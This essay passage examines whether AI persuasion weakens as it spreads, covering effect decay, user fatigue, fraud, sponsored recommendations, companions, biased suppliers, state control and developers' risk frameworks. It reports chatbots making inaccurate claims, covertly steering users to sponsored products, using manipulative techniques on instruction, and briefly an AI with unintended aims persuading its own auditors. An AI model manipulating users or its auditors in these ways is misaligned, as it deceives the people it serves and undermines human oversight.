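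Nobody seems to have tested this. The curve compares single conversations with more or fewer claims, and people might respond differently to a second conversation on another day. One result points weakly in the same direction. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among people who knew more. If chatbots inform the public as they persuade it, later chatbots may reach fewer people who haven't heard their best facts. But people who know more about an issue differ in other ways too, and the comparison is of AI's lead over humans, so it doesn't show how much AI's own effect shrank.

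AI persuaders that run out of facts could also make them up. In the 2025 study, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate by the researchers' standard, but the models and instructions that persuaded best tended to produce more errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to rely on information, the share of accurate claims dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment. Almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

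The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and became no more persuasive. A dishonest persuader may therefore gain little from false claims while there are still enough true ones. False claims would become useful once the true ones were familiar, but the experiments don't recreate such a crowded setting.

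### How long the effect lasts

A fading effect can also look like saturation. In the 2025 study, researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later. By then, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained from a first round of conversations with GPT-4o, and 42 per cent from a second round on a broader set of issues.

The debaters' study followed participants for longer. In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone who had been a target of persuasion to a follow-up survey, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, or about 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

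If the change in opinion shrank by the same proportion every month, and 39 per cent of it remained after the first, less than one per cent would remain after five. The 15 per cent found in 2026 suggests the fading slows and leaves a small lasting change. However, the two studies used different models and issues, and the people who answered a survey months later may not be typical of all participants.

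The effect of a conversation fades even if nobody else sends a message, so fading isn't a cross effect. Other persuaders may speed it up, since people spend the months after a conversation reading the news and hearing other opinions. The experiments cannot show how much of the loss comes from forgetting and how much from contrary messages.

The practical consequence depends on timing. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week doesn't need the effect to survive until the following summer. A government that wants to change opinion for good would have to keep talking to people, and would then depend on whether the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Suppose that it did, that each conversation added 12.9 points, and that 39 per cent of the accumulated effect remained a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect just after each would approach

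$$\frac{12.9}{1 - 0.39} \approx 21$$

points, and it would sink to about 8 before the next. If people tired of the chatbot, the total would level off lower or fall.

### Do people tire of AI persuaders?

Participants in the first three of the 2026 experiments could return for several sessions on different issues, and the 6,923 people in the project averaged 2.7 conversations each. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI's lead over humans was already present in people's first sessions, so it did not appear only after people got used to the task. AI's own effect could still have fallen from one session to the next, because AI could keep its lead while people became harder for everyone to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

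The most direct sign of fatigue comes from an experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted throughout with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

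People chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 per cent when it was human. A persuader with no influence would have scored about 50 per cent, because persuaders argued for each answer equally often. Measured from that baseline, Claude had nearly twice the influence of the humans. Its advantage was largest when it argued for wrong answers, which people accepted 45.7 per cent of the time from Claude and 35.4 per cent from a human.

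People became less likely to follow Claude as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues found no such decline for human persuaders, and attribute it to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. Claude also expressed more conviction than the humans did. Quiz takers who accept a few answers from a very confident partner, then decide those answers look wrong, may stop treating its confidence as a sign of knowledge, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

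The saturation argument requires people to carry their distrust of one AI over to others they have never met. Each quiz taker dealt with one partner throughout, so the decline may concern that partner alone, and the quiz takers did not know for certain that their partner was an AI. Their distrust was also well founded, because the partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time, at random. An AI that was nearly always right, and misled people only where it mattered to its owner, would give them much less reason to become wary.

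Not every experiment of this kind found that people learned. In the study by Fan and colleagues, trust barely fell. In the debaters' study, participants mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims (the correlation between inaccuracy and noticing it was only 0.05), so they had little chance to learn from the errors.

To find out whether fatigue carries over, researchers could randomly assign people to hold no conversations, five or twenty with various AI persuaders over a few weeks. Everyone would then talk to an unfamiliar AI about a new issue. If that AI persuaded people with earlier conversations less than those with none, the difference would be the cross effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some of the relevant data, with over 30,000 turns of conversation from people who returned for several sessions and reported after each one how far the AI had persuaded them. Based on earlier research,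 it predicts that repeated conversations will affect people to varying degrees. If persuasion declined over the sessions, researchers would still need to compare these people with others who had skipped the earlier sessions, because opinions also change with the news.

Fatigue might instead spread through a whole society, as people hear about AI persuasion from friends or encounter it at work. The same AI would then have less effect each year. The two large British studies show no sign of this. Models that relied on information moved people by an average of 10.6 points in the studies that ended in May 2025 and 12.9 points in those that ended a year later. But the later models were mostly newer and the issues were different, so more persuasive models could have hidden growing resistance. Repeating a test every year with the same model, instructions and issues would be much more informative.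 An open model would work well for this, because researchers can keep a copy after the developer has moved on to a newer one.

### What a paid conversation leaves out

The experiments measure the additional effect of AI on people who already see political advertisements, read the news and, in many cases, use AI. But they leave out competition for attention. In the 2026 study, the researchers paid people about £12 an hour and offered them no alternative to the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

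The 2025 study is weak evidence that people would talk to a political chatbot for longer than they have to. Participants could leave with their full fee after two turns, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, unlike someone who gets an unexpected text message.

Ben Tappin (2025), in *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, argues that we should worry more about how many people a message reaches than about how persuasive it is. As Hackenburg and colleagues summarise his argument, pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. If one message moves 1,000 people by five points and another moves a million people by one point, the weaker message has 200 times the total effect.

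Crowding could therefore greatly weaken AI persuasion without changing any laboratory result. In the 2016 text message trial described earlier, between 3.5 and 5.8 per cent of recipients replied. Suppose that four per cent reply to an AI and all of them stay for a full conversation that moves them 12.9 points. The average effect across everyone who got the text is then about half a point. If only one in ten of those who reply stays that long, and the others don't change their minds, the average effect is about 0.05 points.

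*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2026) takes into account the cost of reaching voters. In its experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were talking to it. The 2025 preprint estimates that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by ordinary methods. It also concludes that ordinary methods are currently much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising time but can't make millions of people willing to talk politics with a chatbot.

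Competition for attention could remove that cost advantage. If a campaign pays $3 for each voter it gets into a conversation and persuades one in 20 of them, it spends $60 per persuaded voter (invented figures). If every other campaign adopts the same tool and voters become half as likely to reply, each conversation costs $6 and each persuaded voter $120. The campaign would then do better to go back to television, even though its chatbot is as persuasive as before. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day would pay much less to reach them, because they start the conversations themselves.

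The campaign for the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 could provide the first good field evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns are using AI to text voters, including one by the broadcaster NPR in July and a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports cannot show how many votes the texts win, and companies have an obvious reason to publicise only their successes. No randomised results from the midterms seem to be public yet, and official turnout records won't exist until after the vote.

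Researchers could use those records to test whether AI texts increased turnout, as they did for ordinary texts in 2018. But the ballot is secret, so they would need surveys to find out whether anyone switched candidates. To measure crowding, several organisations would have to coordinate their randomisation so that some voters heard from one AI and others from five.

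## Which risks from persuasive AI would saturation reduce?

A campaign that texts voters has to compete with other messages for their attention, and a rival campaign tries to undo any effect it has. Few other uses of persuasive AI face both obstacles.

### Elections with rivals on both sides

The saturation argument is strongest for mass political messaging in a two-sided election, because voters' attention is scarce and the two campaigns' efforts offset each other. Suppose conversations with a campaign's AI would raise its candidate's lead by half a point if no other campaign had such a tool. If campaigns everywhere adopt the technology and voters become half as likely to reply, the gain drops to 0.25 points. If the opponent's AI operation is four fifths as large, it takes back 0.2 points. That leaves a net gain of 0.05 points, a tenth of what researchers would have estimated from an experiment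 before the technology spread.

Nearly half of this reduction depends on the opponent having a comparable AI. An opponent without one could hire people instead, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of the 275 people they tested individually was more persuasive than the average AI. Voters may also hear from only one side in a small local race.

### Fraud when attempts are nearly free

Swindlers can profit even if they persuade only a small share of the people they target. Suppose they make a million attempts a year and one in 10,000 succeeds, so 100 people lose money. AI then makes attempts so cheap that swindlers make 100 million a year. People grow warier and filters improve, until only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. Each attempt is a tenth as effective, but the number of victims rises from 100 to 1,000 a year.

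More generally, let the success rate $p$ fall as the number of attempts $N$ rises, so that $p = kN^{-e}$. The number of victims is

$$Np = kN^{1-e}$$

which falls only if $e$ is greater than 1. In the example, $e$ is 0.5, because a hundredfold rise in attempts divides the success rate by the square root of 100.

The cost of an attempt determines how far this goes. Swindlers have a reason to keep making more attempts until $pL = c$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $L$ is the average sum they steal from a victim and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. If they steal $5,000 from each victim, an attempt that costs 50 cents is worth making as long as at least one in 10,000 succeeds. At 5 cents, one in 100,000 is enough. A tenfold fall in cost could therefore account for the entire change in the example.

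If people can notice only a fixed number of messages, $e$ is 1 for all messages taken together, and the total effect stays flat. But that limit covers honest and dishonest messages combined, so if frauds rise from one in 100 of the messages people notice to one in ten, people notice ten times as many frauds.

Wariness also protects the public less well from fraud than from political persuasion, because a swindler can make a living from the few least wary people, while a campaign has to move many voters. Swindlers also have little trouble avoiding repetition. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), AI lets investment swindlers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

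Long frauds have so far needed a lot of labour. In a typical cryptocurrency investment scam, somebody contacts the victim by text message or on a dating app, introduces them to supposed experts, and shows them fake profits to encourage larger payments. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. If AI held the conversations instead, the number of workers would no longer limit the scale of these scams.

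### What the loss figures show about AI

In 2025, the FBI received reports of $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime, up 26 per cent in a year. It classed 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4.3 per cent of the total. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related amount. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not published such a figure before, so it can't yet show a trend.

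AI's true share could be much higher or somewhat lower. AI-related scams account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap could also exist because most of these scams didn't use AI. Some victims may wrongly blame AI. The $893 million in AI-related losses includes losses to cloned voices and faked videos of celebrities, which work by impersonation and are weak evidence of how well AI persuades people in conversation.

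Other estimates of total losses vary widely. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion, plus another $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation based its estimate on the FBI's figures, and both of its numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so they provide no independent evidence of AI's share.

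Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while complaints rose only from about 792,000 to just over a million. Most of the growth therefore came from larger losses per complaint, rather than from more victims as in the invented example. Nobody counts the attempts, so we can't tell from these figures whether the success rate has fallen, but total losses have kept growing despite years of public warnings.

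### Assistants that recommend products

People open an AI assistant because they want its answer, so it already has their attention. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what a company could do with that attention. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, which they expected to receive afterwards. Some used a search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one 20 per cent of the time.

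| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

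Putting the sponsored books first had little effect on people's choices. Instructing the chatbot to promote them made people far more likely to choose one, partly, perhaps, because the chatbot undersold the alternatives. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and attached caveats mainly to the unsponsored ones. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end in the choice of a sponsored book, although the researchers did not randomise the chatbot's tactics. Persuasive messages can offset each other only if somebody makes the case for the rival product, and here the chatbot promoting the sponsored books also described their rivals.

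Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels don't significantly reduce persuasion, but labels may still have some effect. The people who saw labels took part in a separate study about two weeks after the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The 5.7-point difference also has a margin of error of about seven points, so labels may have cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by as much as 12 points. Even then, nearly half would have chosen one.

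Most participants cared little about the book, which is a better reason for caution. More than 60 per cent took a dollar instead when the researchers offered it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People choosing a pension or a car may be much harder to steer.

Saturation could still reduce what the sponsors gain. If every publisher paid for promotion, the chatbot couldn't favour every book over the others, and each payment would bring in fewer extra sales. But the chatbot's owner could sell the promotion to the highest bidder. Publishers would then bid away most of their profit from it, and readers would still get slanted advice.

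Learning might protect users better. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with about one point in the search group. This suggests that some people reject a chatbot's recommendation when they learn it was sponsored. But only 22 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias by themselves. Salvi and colleagues suggest that this share may rise as shoppers hear more about AI persuasion.

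### Companions and long-term trust

Friends and partners influence people's views partly because they spend a lot of time together. No campaign could afford to employ a friend for every voter, but a company that supplies AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, could provide something close to that. The effect of one conversation fades, but a companion can return to the subject the next evening. Scarce attention may even strengthen its influence, because somebody who already spends two hours a day with one companion has little time for a rival company's, and may see less of human friends who would disagree with it.

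Experience with an assistant or companion can also make people less wary. Someone who asks about recipes, train times and tax forms finds out whether most of the answers are right. After a thousand good answers, they have reason to trust the assistant on such questions, and may extend that trust to questions they can't check, such as which party has the better health policy. But an assistant that was dishonest only about health policy would have given the same thousand answers.

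However, the experiments on AI persuasion have been too short to show what happens over years. Many people stay married for decades to someone whose politics they don't share, which suggests that closeness and time don't always change people's views. Users might also leave an AI companion that kept steering them, if they noticed.

### Companies that supply both sides

If two rival campaigns use the same AI, the company that supplies it can favour one by making the model argue better for that side. The bias may also be unintentional, because models seem to argue more convincingly for the side they would choose. Equal access doesn't help the disadvantaged campaign, and wider use of AI increases the damage.

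Suppose that campaigns A and B each put in 90 units of effort with human staff and 10 with AI, and that AI is 1.5 times as effective when it argues for A. In the contest model, A's share of the audience is

$$\frac{90 + 1.5 \times 10}{(90 + 1.5 \times 10) + (90 + 10)} \approx 51\%$$

If both campaigns raise their AI effort to 910 units, A's share becomes

$$\frac{90 + 1.5 \times 910}{(90 + 1.5 \times 910) + (90 + 910)} \approx 59\%$$

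In this case, the spread of persuasive technology turns a negligible bias into a decisive one. Public distrust of AI would reduce the advantage by making AI effort less effective on both sides, but clutter that affected human and AI messages equally would not change it.

Competition between suppliers would help if campaigns could switch to a model that argued their case well, but not if all the leading models leaned the same way. Researchers could look for a bias by giving a model matching instructions for each side and testing its arguments on randomly chosen voters. A bias that appeared only in conversations with certain users would be harder to find.

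An AI system might also have aims that its developer did not intend, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such a system could persuade its auditors. A handful of auditors might decide after a single conversation, so clutter and wear-out would offer almost no protection. A second AI could argue the opposite case, as in the debate experiments, but that would help only if it did not share the first AI's aims.

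### Governments that control the channel

A government that controls both the media and the available chatbots can prevent opposing messages from offsetting its own. The effect of one independent television channel on Russia's 1999 election suggests how much protection citizens lose without those messages. Persuading each citizen personally used to require a huge number of party workers, but a state-approved assistant could do it while answering questions about school or work.

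The other mechanisms still apply to some extent. People get bored with official slogans, and many would rather watch a football match than the leader's speech. But AI can vary the slogans and work them into conversations that citizens start. Distrust is a more serious obstacle for the government, because people who have caught officials lying may doubt the next claim however it is worded.

But that distrust doesn't help citizens learn what is true, and in a closed system they may have no better source. Advertisers and swindlers need people to believe them, but a government that mainly wants to prevent organised opposition may succeed if citizens believe nobody, including one another. So even if saturation made it harder for such a government to win sincere supporters, it might not weaken the government's hold on power.

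### How developers treat the risk

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

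In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India rated their views on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read one-sided information cards. The comparison therefore shows what the model added to already slanted information. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations it was also told to use particular manipulative techniques, and in others it was told not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, including by committing money.

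The model used manipulative techniques when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a reassuring result about politics in Britain would not show that a model was safe for financial advice in India. How often the model used the techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. The measure of success also includes changes caused by sound arguments, so it can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

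Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful both in itself, because it undermines a person's judgement, and when it leads to bad decisions. The saturation argument addresses only the second kind of harm. If each attempt to manipulate somebody is wrong whether or not it works, a hundred attempts that mostly fail could be worse than one that succeeds. The argument is also weaker in finance and health, two of the three areas the researchers tested, because people seeking advice there may not hear from a competing persuader.

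OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction by removing persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated 15 April, tracks three areas of capability and lists others that need more research, but persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

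According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Political persuasion doesn't fit the last criterion well, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Saturation would be another reason to doubt that the danger is severe. The criteria give less reason to leave out fraud, because victims often never recover their money.

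Some critics objected when OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its existing guidelines. When OpenAI tracks a capability, it tests how far a new model has advanced and requires stronger safeguards once the model passes a threshold. That protection is lost if OpenAI relies instead on a ban on campaigning, which stays the same however persuasive the model becomes.

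The ban also doesn't cover some of the risks that saturation would reduce least, such as a chatbot that steers its users toward a sponsor's products or a company that biases its own model. For these risks, the public has to rely largely on documents such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the published rules, but the company writes the rules and can change them.

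Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after its new model, Astra, came close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement. Persuasion was therefore apparently still not a tracked risk, and concern about hacking is not an obvious reason to bring it back.
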